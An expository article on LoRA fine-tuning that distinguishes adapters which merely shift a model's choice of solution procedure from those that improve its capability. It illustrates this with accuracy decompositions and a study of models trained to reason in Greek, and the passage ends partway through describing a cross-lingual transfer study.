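# LoRA fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour without improving its performance: nudges and capability gains

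## Low-rank adapters and what an accuracy score records

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to change how a large language model behaves without retraining all of it. The method keeps the model's existing weights fixed and trains a small add-on, the LoRA adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes it as the standard approach to fine-tuning large models.

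An adapter can change which method a model uses for a task, which language it reasons in, or whether it writes code, without changing its accuracy. Such a change is a nudge. An adapter can also make the model better at carrying out the task, which is a capability gain. The two are easy to confuse, partly because most experiments report only accuracy. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what an adapter does to a model and what determines accuracy.

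### Weights, hidden states and fine-tuning

Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers stored mostly in matrices (rectangular tables). The model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each of which multiplies them by its matrices to produce new lists. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, each block has six main matrices. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two are in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

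A token's hidden state is the list that represents it partway through the stack. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, the hidden state between blocks has 4,096 entries. A matrix W turns an input list x into an output list h = Wx. After the last block, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and begins again. The model therefore writes a worked solution to a maths problem one token at a time, and a few early tokens can commit it to a method. For example, a solution that starts by undoing the last step of the problem will probably continue working backwards.

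Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The base model is the model before that fine-tuning, even if its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which requires a lot of memory. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes of graphics-card memory per billion weights, or 128 gigabytes for a model with eight billion. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new copy of the model for every task.

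### The LoRA update

LoRA freezes the matrix W and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The experimenter sets the rank, r, far below d and k. The constant α scales the addition to W.

With the adapter in place, the matrix produces h = Wx + (α/r)BAx. First, A reduces the input list x to r numbers. Then B expands those numbers into a list of length d, which the model scales by α/r and adds to Wx. At rank 8, the adapter's contribution at that matrix passes through only eight numbers, so it is always a mixture of the same eight directions, whatever the input.

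Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts all 16,777,216 of its weights. A rank-8 adapter for the same matrix has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers in each of A and B, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.39% of the original. For a d × k matrix, a rank-r adapter has (d + k)r numbers, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter. For a square matrix the share is 2r/d, so a given rank takes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, came to about 2.3% of its parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports about 3 million numbers in a rank-1 adapter spread over all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which is less than 0.04% of the model.

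When two experiments use different settings, it helps to compare their values of α/r, the factor that multiplies BA. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained with r = 64 and α = 128, which gives a factor of 2. The equation-solving adapters in the *Dichotomy* experiments had r = 32 and α = 32, which gives a factor of 1. Thinking Machines found that dividing by r makes the best learning rate (the size of each training step) almost independent of the rank.

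At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Any later difference comes from changes to A and B during training. After training, an engineer can compute the sum W′ and store it in place of W, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. Subtracting the same product restores the base model.

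A small adapter can have a large effect. In the Thinking Machines experiments, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example answers. It did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some runs it also did worse with large training batches, regardless of the adapter's rank. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adapting the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of parameters. So we can't judge from an adapter's parameter count whether it has nudged a model or improved it.

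### Two ways to train an adapter

LoRA determines which numbers can change during training, and the choice of what they change towards is separate. Experiments in this field mostly use one of two kinds of training, or both in sequence. Either kind works with an adapter or with all the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt x and a response y that the experimenter wants the model to imitate. Training raises the sum of log π(y | x) over all the pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. At each position in the response, the loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next, and training adjusts the trainable parameters to make that token more probable.

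The response usually includes the working as well as the answer. In the *Dichotomy* experiments, the model was trained three times on 50,000 worked solutions of equations, with the loss computed on both the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens. Such training pushes the model towards the method in the examples, whether or not it could already solve the problems another way. If every example works backwards, the model learns to work backwards, and its accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same.

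In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, the experimenter supplies problems and a way to check the final answer, but needs no example solutions. The model writes attempts, and each one gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward.

A common version compares several attempts at the same problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used groups of eight. If two of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences (some versions rescale them first). When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem on that step.

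The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation. But the update applies to the whole text of an attempt, including its method. If working forwards succeeds more often than working backwards on some type of problem, training makes the phrases that begin a forward solution more probable on those problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a model's choice of method as a side effect of rewarding correct answers.

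Marking an answer right or wrong also provides little information. Thinking Machines estimate that it provides roughly one bit per attempt, so a run on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million parameters in their rank-1 adapter. They offer this as the reason reinforcement learning with rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in their maths experiments.

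### From outputs to an accuracy score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. GSM8K, which appears throughout this literature, has 1,319 test problems in grade-school arithmetic. Accuracy is the share of problems that a model answers correctly. Because the model produces text, someone has to decide how to mark that text right or wrong.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple scoring procedure in full. The prompt consists of the word "Problem", the text of the problem, and the word "Solution". The model generates the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) and stops after at most 512 tokens. A script then searches the output for a number that follows "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign, and compares it with the correct answer. Taken literally, the search pattern would read 1,200 as 1 and miss an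 amount with a dollar sign in front of it, so a model could lose marks for formatting even when its arithmetic is correct.

Larger test suites follow the same steps with more care. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* limits ordinary models to 16,384 output tokens. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can use as many as their developers permit. The methodology uses greedy decoding for ordinary models and normally sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 for reasoning models. On some open-ended questions, a second language model judges whether the answer matches the reference. When a test runs several times, the score is the share of correct attempts across all runs.

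Each of these settings can change the score of an unchanged model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on three sets of maths problems and found that changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Scores also fell when shorter token limits cut solutions off before the answer, or when the prompt left out the chat format used in a model's training. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, describes how a 512-token limit and a loose search pattern made a trained model look broken. With the model's long preliminary thinking switched off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a stricter pattern, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for its base model. Verma changed all three settings at once, so it is unclear which one had caused the problem, but the case supports Verma's rule that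 the base model and the fine-tuned model must be evaluated with the same script.

Accuracy scores can mislead even when the same script produces them. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters of five ranks, from 8 to 128, on two models and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 81.65% to between 65% and 71%, depending on the rank, while that of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 58.30% to between 67% and 75%. These changes alone don't show that the adapters made Llama worse at arithmetic or Qwen better. Before any fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored 11.30% on a medical test with four options per question, where random guessing would give 25%. The most likely explanation is that exact matching rejected many answers for their form. If so, some of Qwen's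 apparent gain on GSM8K may also come from learning to put the final number where the script checks for it.

Even if the script reads every answer properly, the score records only whether each answer is right or wrong and discards the working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways bad working can get full marks. If a problem asks only for m + n, a model that finds 9 and 20 gets the same credit as one that finds 7 and 22, since both give 29. In another case, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line writes x = 73, which is correct.

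How often this happens depends on the problems and on what counts as bad working. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct solutions (6.6%) scored 3 or less on a measure of reasoning quality. The study's human graders gave credit for covering a standard list of steps. If the automatic measure works the same way, a few of the 66 may be sound solutions that took an unusual route.

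Correct answers reached by different valid methods matter more here than those reached by luck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built their problems so that each can be solved in two ways. In one problem, the arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12. Someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. A forward solution follows the steps in order, writes x + 3 + 1 = 3, and finds x = −1, which is 10 on this clock. A backward solution starts from the result and undoes the steps, calculating 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is again 10. Because both solutions give the same answer, the script scores them the same.

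Two models could both score 80% on a mixed set of such problems even if one always works forwards and the other chooses at random between working forwards and backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained models very much like these. The score doesn't show whether the same further training would improve both models equally.

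## Choosing a procedure versus carrying it out better

A model's accuracy depends on which procedures it uses and how often each leads to the right answer. A procedure is a recognisable way of solving a task, such as working forwards, working backwards or writing code. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) similarly defines a strategy as the broad, reusable method behind a solution, excluding wording and formatting. It describes a model's answers as coming from a router, which picks a strategy for each problem, and a generator, which writes a solution using that strategy. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for both jobs, so an adapter can change which strategy the model picks or how it carries that strategy out.

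### Splitting a change in accuracy

Take a single problem. Let p(s) be the probability that the model uses procedure s on it, and a(s) the probability that the model gets the right answer when it does. If every attempt counts as exactly one procedure, the model's accuracy on that problem is

A = Σ p(s)·a(s)

where the sum runs over all the procedures.

The formula explains the tie at 80% between a model that always works forwards and one that chooses at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two types of problem. An evaluation problem gives the starting number and asks for the result, which suits working forwards. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number, which suits working backwards. Models that had learned only one method, through LoRA fine-tuning on worked solutions, solved nearly all the problems that suited it and roughly 55% to 65% of the others. If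 these figures are rounded to 100% and 60%, a model that always works forwards averages 80% across the two types, and a model that chooses at random gets 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% on each type.

Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the probabilities from p₁ and a₁ to p₂ and a₂. Accuracy changes by

ΔA = Σ (p₂a₂ − p₁a₁)

Each term in this sum equals (p₂ − p₁)·(a₁ + a₂)/2 + (a₂ − a₁)·(p₁ + p₂)/2. To check this, multiply out the brackets: p₂a₁ and p₁a₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Therefore

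ΔA = Σ Δp·(mean a) + Σ (mean p)·Δa

where each mean is the average of the values before and after fine-tuning. The first sum is the selection term, the part of the change that comes from using the procedures in different proportions. The second is the execution term, the part that comes from carrying them out better or worse. Nothing is left over.

A nudge is a change in p(s) that leaves A where it was, within a margin the experimenter states. A selection gain is a rise in A that comes from using a better, already available procedure more often or on the right problems. An execution gain is a rise in a(s), the accuracy when the procedure is held fixed. A capability gain is either an execution gain or a working procedure that the base model could not carry out even when prompted or made to try.

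Three cases show the differences. In each, the base model has two procedures, uses each half the time, and scores 60%.

| Case | Use of the two procedures | Success rates | Accuracy | Selection term | Execution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nudge | 50/50 → 95/5 | 60% and 60%, unchanged | 60% → 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Selection gain | 50/50 → 95/5 | 90% and 30%, unchanged | 60% → 87% | +27 points | 0 |
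| 3. Execution gain | 50/50, unchanged | 60% and 60% → 80% and 60% | 60% → 70% | 0 | +10 points |

In the second case, accuracy after training is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. The score rises by 27 points, although the model carries out neither procedure better than before. In the third case, the model does improve at something, but the score rises by only 10 points. The size of a gain therefore doesn't show whether the model carries out a procedure better or only chooses the better procedure more often.

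Demographers have long used this split to compare populations. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, apply it to the life expectancy gap between Spanish women and men, which is partly due to differences in education. They credit the formulas to Kitagawa (1955) and warn that only the total of the first sum is meaningful. In the second case above, the better procedure contributes 0.45 × 90 = 40.5 points and the worse one −0.45 × 30 = −13.5. Neither contribution could occur by itself, because the model can only use one procedure more by using another less.

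When use and success change together, the split between selection and execution also depends on a convention. Suppose both procedures start with a 60% success rate, use moves from 50/50 to 95/5, and the favoured procedure improves to 80%. Accuracy rises by 19 points, of which the formula assigns 4.5 to selection and 14.5 to execution. Selection would get 0 points if the change in use were valued at the old success rates, and 9 if it were valued at the new ones. Averaging the two is a reasonable compromise, but an experimenter should also report p and a.

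When a test set has several types of problem, the experimenter has to compute the split for each problem, or at least for each type, and then average the results. Otherwise the calculation can miss gains from matching the procedure to the problem. For example, if the random chooser learns to work forwards on every evaluation problem and backwards on every inversion problem, its accuracy rises from 80% to 100%. But it still uses each procedure half the time, and each procedure still averages 80% over the whole set, so a calculation from these averages predicts no change.

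An unchanged score can hide an improvement. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002) give a demographic example in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*. Between 1991 and 1997 the Dutch death rate rose slightly, by 0.012 per thousand people a year. Falling death rates at given ages would have lowered it by 0.075 a year, but the population was also shifting towards ages with higher death rates, which added 0.087. Similarly, if a model uses two procedures equally often and each is 60% accurate, an adapter could raise the first to 80% but make the model always use the second. The selection term is then −5 points and the execution term +5, so accuracy stays at 60%. Such an adapter has both nudged the model and given it a capability gain that its ordinary answers don't show.

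### Measuring how well a procedure works

An experimenter can estimate p(s) by sorting a model's ordinary solutions by procedure and counting them. The share of correct answers among the solutions that used s is an unreliable estimate of a(s) when the model uses different procedures on different problems.

Suppose that half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Working forwards solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Working backwards solves 95% and 50%, so it is better on both. But if the model works forwards on the easy problems and backwards on the hard ones, the measured success rates will be 90% for working forwards and 50% for working backwards, which makes the worse procedure look much better. Used on every problem, working forwards would score 60% and working backwards 72.5%.

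If an adapter makes this model work backwards on every problem, overall accuracy rises only from 70% to 72.5%, but the apparent success rate of working backwards rises from 50% to 72.5%. The second increase occurs only because the model now uses the procedure on easy problems too, so a careless analyst would wrongly report a large gain in execution.

Psychologists studying arithmetic faced the same difficulty. Luwel and Verschaffel (2008), in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*, note that a strategy will seem more efficient than it is if people mainly use it on easy problems, or if the most able people favour it. To get unbiased estimates of how well strategies work, Siegler and Lemaire (1997) used the choice/no-choice method in *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication*. Each participant chooses strategies freely in one condition,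 and in each of the other conditions must use a single assigned strategy for every problem.

Luwel and Verschaffel used the method with schoolchildren and university students, who had to find the number of green blocks in a grid of 49 squares. Participants could add up the blocks, or count the empty squares and subtract from 49, which is quicker when the grid is nearly full. In one condition they chose freely, which showed which strategies they used and how often. In the others they had to use a given strategy, which showed how fast and accurate each one was. Comparing the two kinds of condition showed whether people chose well.

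The same reasoning applies to language models. To measure a(s), the experimenter must make the model use s on all the problems, including those where it would normally use another procedure. Sampling many solutions to each problem removes part of the bias, because the experimenter can then compare attempts at the same problem. But this gives no estimate for a procedure the model never chooses on that problem.

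This gap matters most when a procedure appears only after fine-tuning. Suppose a base model always works forwards and scores 60%, while the fine-tuned model always writes code and scores 90%. If the base model would also have scored 90% when made to write code, the whole 30-point gain is selection. If the base model's code would always have failed, training has added a procedure that the base model lacked. The execution term is then +45 points and the selection term is −15, which is negative because code succeeds 45% of the time on average across the two models, less than the 60% for working forwards. The models' ordinary answers look the same in both scenarios, so distinguishing them requires making the base model write code.

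### What it means to have a capability

Making a model use a procedure only makes sense if the model can have abilities that its ordinary answers don't show. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that researchers form an impression of what a model can do from its behaviour in particular contexts, because they can't observe capabilities directly.

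There are at least two ways to make that impression precise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a definition based on a specified set of inputs, under which a model can add two-digit numbers if it outputs the correct sums over that set. Under the other definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit that can add, even an inactive one. The first definition is easier to test, but it counts a model as incapable if the model can add but usually does something else. The second includes unused abilities, but it could also include abilities that no one can get the model to use.

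Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it on a given occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one language. A listener who never hears the second language would be wrong to conclude that the speaker doesn't know it.

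They also found something similar in small image generators, which they trained without LoRA on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which were not in the training images. At one stage of training, the models drew the wrong picture when prompted, but drew the right one when the researchers directly altered their internal representations. The models responded correctly to the prompt only later in training. These are toy models, and the result may not carry over to language models, but it shows that an ability can exist before ordinary prompting reveals it.

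In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue that an account of capability must meet three requirements: it must demand reliable success, allow a model to keep an ability while failing to show it, and exclude success by coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

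Harding and Sharadin themselves say that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. There must be some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, in which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. They use "trying" without assuming anything about intentions, and offer a behavioural test for it. If a model asked "What is 23 + 34?" is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and looks for conditions in which the rest are reliably correct.

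This separates how often a model attempts something from how often its attempts succeed, as the formula for accuracy separates p(s) from a(s). Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. They argue that this training makes models much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but, for most tasks, doesn't change how often their attempts succeed. Similarly, a nudge changes how often a model tries working backwards, but not how often it succeeds when it does.

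One difficulty with the account is that a model might be so thoroughly trained against a task that nothing would make it try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but crediting it with the ability seems wrong. Harding and Sharadin therefore require an action that is practically available to the model and would typically lead to success. For a text model, they measure availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant text, so having a capability is partly a matter of degree.

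A second difficulty is that their behavioural test can't distinguish two procedures that always produce the same output. Forward and backward solutions end in the same number, so changing the numbers in the problem doesn't show which one the model used. The experimenter has to read the working or look inside the model.

### Four hard examples

If a model correctly answers "nineteen" but the grading script looks for "19", the recorded success rate is zero. An adapter that teaches the model to write digits will raise a(s) with the procedure held fixed, so it technically produces an execution gain under the definition. The sensible response is to fix the grader and measure again. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at coding after an update because the test couldn't handle a superficial change in how the model laid out its code. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop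 for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the similar point that capability should mean a stable pattern over many similar test items, because a single failure may come from misreading the answer. The exception is a task that requires a particular format. If another program must read the output, a model that can't produce the right format can't do the task.

Suppose a model uses a procedure in one of every 10,000 samples, and the procedure succeeds 90% of the time when used. Then 0.009% of samples contain a correct answer reached this way, and drawing 10,000 samples gives about a 59% chance of seeing at least one. On the conditional account, the model is capable of the procedure, though the procedure is barely available in practice. An adapter that makes the procedure common has produced a selection gain or a nudge.

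A rare correct answer is much weaker evidence of capability than rare use of a procedure that works. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It will eventually produce any given answer, but we would not say it can do arithmetic. The problems Krishnamurthy and colleagues used have only 11 possible answers, so 50 random guesses would include the right one about 99% of the time. A high pass@k (the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct) at large k may therefore come from a rare sound procedure or from luck. To find out which, the experimenter has to make the model use the procedure repeatedly.

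A model that has seen the test problems can score 100% without being able to solve new ones. If recalling an answer counted as a procedure with a perfect success rate, training on the test set would count as a capability gain. To prevent this, the procedure must be reusable, as Altabaa and Lafferty's definition requires, and the test problems must be new to both models. Harding and Sharadin would change the problem and check whether the answer changes correctly with it. They do accept that a model can be said to have the ability in a setting where it will only ever meet problems it has memorised, even though it lacks the general ability.

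Accuracy ignores length, so an adapter that cuts solutions to a third of their tokens without changing the share of correct answers has produced no capability gain as defined here. The change is a nudge if the model has switched to a shorter procedure, but not if it has only dropped repetition. Luwel and Verschaffel, however, count speed as well as accuracy when they measure how efficiently people carry out a strategy, and shorter solutions do have practical benefits. Three short attempts now use as many tokens as one long one did. If each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, which helps when someone can check the answers. Short solutions are also more likely to fit within a strict token limit. The same adapter can therefore show a large accuracy gain under a strict limit and none under a generous one, so any claim about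 accuracy should state the limit.

### Whether a selection gain is a new ability

Under the definitions used here, a selection gain is not a capability gain. Some would disagree, partly over terminology and partly over substance.

The argument for the definition is that the base model could already carry out the better procedure. In the second worked case, the model succeeded 90% of the time when it used that procedure, both before and after training. Training changed how often the model chose it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues interpret most of the improvement in their own experiments the same way. Reinforcement learning taught a small model to match methods to problems, and they saw no new methods emerge. They leave open whether longer training on hard problems can produce new methods, and cite work suggesting it can.

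But knowing which method to use is arguably an ability too. A student who can integrate by parts and by substitution, but chooses between them at random, still has something to learn. In the psychological framework that Luwel and Verschaffel use, strategic competence has four parts: which strategies a person has, how often they use each one, how efficiently they use it, and how well they match strategies to problems. In the block-counting task, a person who can both add and subtract still has to work out when subtracting becomes better.

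Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues supports the idea that a model can solve each part of a problem without being able to solve the whole. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on chains of three to five linked problems. This improved performance on the chains substantially when earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. When the supervised training had included only single problems, the model could solve the parts but did not improve on the chains. The researchers note that this is in tension with a study by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Combining procedures differs from choosing between them, but both involve knowledge that testing each procedure alone would miss.

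Harding and Sharadin's account doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how one describes the task. The base model can do the task "solve this by working backwards", but if the task is "solve a mixed set of these problems", it tries and often fails. Even if it would succeed with the right prompt for each problem, whoever chose the prompts would be supplying the knowledge of which method suits which problem. Harding and Sharadin worry about a related case, in which a model succeeds by repeating information from the prompt.

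A useful check is therefore whether one instruction would work for the whole test set. In the second worked case, "always use the first procedure" would work, and the base model needs no new knowledge to follow it. When a selection gain depends on telling problems apart, no fixed choice of method reproduces it, and the case for calling it a new ability is stronger. How much stronger depends on whether the base model could already tell the problems apart. Altabaa and Lafferty read information about strategies from a pretrained model's hidden states before training a router. This is evidence that the model represents its strategies, but not that it represents which one would work best.

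Whether a gain counts as selection or execution depends on how procedures are defined. Suppose "working backwards" covers a careful version that succeeds 90% of the time and a hasty one that succeeds 30% of the time, and training moves the model from an even mixture to 95% careful. An experimenter who treats working backwards as one procedure sees its success rate rise from 60% to 87% and reports an execution gain, while one who separates the two versions reports a selection gain from the same data. If every possible text counted as its own procedure, all learning would be selection, because each text is either right or wrong and its success rate can never change. The claim that training "only selects" what a model could already do is therefore empty unless it comes with a list of procedures, preferably fixed before the experimenter looks at the results.

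Given such a list, separating the two kinds of gain helps show how much improvement is still possible. On any problem, a model that only changes which procedure it chooses can't exceed the success rate of its best procedure. In the second worked case that limit is 90%, and the adapter has already reached 87%, so more training of the same kind can add at most 3 points. Any further improvement requires better execution or a new procedure.

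## Adapters that change the procedure and leave accuracy unchanged

In the clearest example of a procedure changing while the score barely changed, LoRA adapters switched models from reasoning mostly in English to reasoning in Greek. It is harder to show that accuracy stayed the same than that the procedure changed, because most experiments only fail to find a difference, and a small or noisy test will miss many real differences.

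### Models that began to reason in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, worked with three model families: Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and NVIDIA's Nemotron. All are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel feed-forward blocks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. Each model has 21 to 36 billion weights but uses about 4 billion per token. The models could answer questions asked in Greek, but they wrote their reasoning mostly in English, so a user who read only Greek couldn't check it.

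The researchers trained LoRA adapters (rank 32, α = 64) by supervised fine-tuning in a single pass over the data. Their full dataset had 118,092 rows, mostly in Greek. Half of the rows (59,107) included written reasoning, and the rest were ordinary questions, answers and conversations. They made most of the reasoning examples by translating questions from English datasets and having commercial language models solve them in Greek. They kept a solution only if its final answer matched the known one.

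A reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its answer) counted as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek, ignoring code and mathematical notation. None of 1,000 traces from the base model passed, nor did any of the 5,156 traces on the full benchmark. A typical trace was in English with some Greek words mixed in. After fine-tuning, between 97.4% and 98.1% of traces from each of the four released models passed.

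The researchers' first adapters had too strong an effect. One Qwen model, trained to reason only in Greek, failed to follow an instruction to reason in English on all 1,000 problems. To train the released models, the researchers paired Greek problems and solutions with their English originals. The released Qwen model reasoned in Greek on 98% of the Greek questions and in English on all 1,900 English ones.

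This is a nudge if the base model could already reason in Greek, and a capability gain if nothing could make it do so. When the researchers told the base Qwen model to reason in Greek, it still reasoned in English 72% of the time and never fully in Greek. But they tried only plain instructions, not examples of Greek reasoning in the prompt, which might have worked. The base model already wrote Greek fairly well. In a small grammar test, 41 of its 58 answers had no errors, compared with 42 after fine-tuning. The base model could probably already reason in Greek but rarely did, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

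### What happened to the Greek models' accuracy

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 Greek problems in mathematics, commonsense and logic, and averaged the three scores. The base Qwen model scored 77.2, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. When every problem counted equally, the base model and one of the fine-tuned versions both scored 72.9%, but the median trace shrank from 1,010 words to 150. Computation fell by less than the word count, because Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. The released Qwen model used a third as many tokens as its base model, while the released GPT-OSS model used 1.6 times as many as its base model.

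The formula for accuracy predicts a flat score if reasoning in Greek succeeds about as often as reasoning in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested this with a design similar to psychologists' no-choice method. They gave a fine-tuned model the same problems, fixed the language of the answer, and varied only the language of the reasoning. Accuracy in the two languages differed by 1.4 points, well within the uncertainty of about ±4. In an earlier comparison, Greek had scored 17.5 points lower, but only because the English questions were easier overall.

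The unchanged accuracy also depends on a generous token limit. The base model scored 77.2 with a limit of 4,096 tokens but 20.8 with a limit of 1,536, where it failed to reach an answer on 670 of the 1,000 problems. At the lower limit, the adapter would probably have seemed to produce a large gain.

The released models did worse than these comparisons suggest. On the full benchmark of 5,156 problems, the released Qwen model scored 73.7%, compared with 80.6% for its base. None of the four released models matched its base on mathematics, commonsense or logic.

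Formatting explains part of the gap. The prompt specified a final line stating the answer, and the released Qwen model left it out on 24% of the problems. Among responses that included the line, the model scored 95.8% on mathematics and its base model scored 96.0%, but it was still 4 points behind on commonsense and about 3 behind on logic. The comparison is imperfect because the two models omitted the line on different problems. On 14 general tests that required no written reasoning, the Qwen model's average stayed within about 0.1 points of the base model's in both languages.

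A later stage of reinforcement learning, again with rank-32 LoRA, fixed the formatting. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with eight attempts at each, and rewarded correct answers, the requested final line and finishing within the token limit. The share of responses without the final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and the share that put the answer inside the reasoning section fell from 3.5% to zero. The model still reasoned in Greek on 98.2% of Greek questions, although the reward did not encourage this.

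As a control, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained another copy with random rewards, which in earlier work had raised the scores of Qwen models but left some other families no better. This copy still omitted the line on 22.1% of problems, so the repair came from the content of the real rewards. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2% with the real rewards and to 74.0% with the random ones. The researchers don't call this a gain, because runs of their supervised training had differed by more than that through chance alone. The rise may still be real, since three versions with somewhat different rewards all finished between 77.0% and 77.2%, and better formatting would explain an increase. However, all three used the same random seed, so their agreement is weak evidence of what another seed would have produced.

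### Style, written strategies and reading in other languages

In an older example involving style, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). The models had 1.5 to 13 billion weights and were trained on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of imitation data, according to the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. The models became better at following instructions and picked up ChatGPT's style and persona, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving.

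In this study, people judging answers by eye mistook a change of style for a gain in ability. The study covered supervised fine-tuning in general and did not focus on LoRA. It also wasn't designed to show that accuracy stayed within a given margin.

In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model read three example questions with their answers and write a strategy, a set of general instructions for that type of task. A second model then followed the strategy on new questions. The researchers trained the first model, Qwen3-8B, with a rank-16 LoRA adapter on its attention matrices. It learned to imitate strategies from Google's Gemini 3 Flash that had all produced better answers than the example questions alone.

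After training, the model repeated itself less and followed the required format more often. On the kinds of task it had trained on, the share of correctly formatted strategies rose from 6.7% to 62.1%. The second model's answers also became more consistent, but they were correct slightly less often. When it answered the same question three times, its most common answer made up 70.1% of the attempts on average, up from 59.6%.

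So imitating useful strategies did not make the new strategies more useful. This is a weaker example of a nudge than the Greek one because formatting and repetition are features of wording, which can change while the strategy still describes the same procedure. The final score also depends on the second model, which may have failed to follow a good strategy.

In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) studied whether LoRA training on Arabic helps with related languages. They trained rank-32 adapters for seven models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on 100 new questions each in Hebrew, Amharic, Maltese, Japanese, Korean and French.

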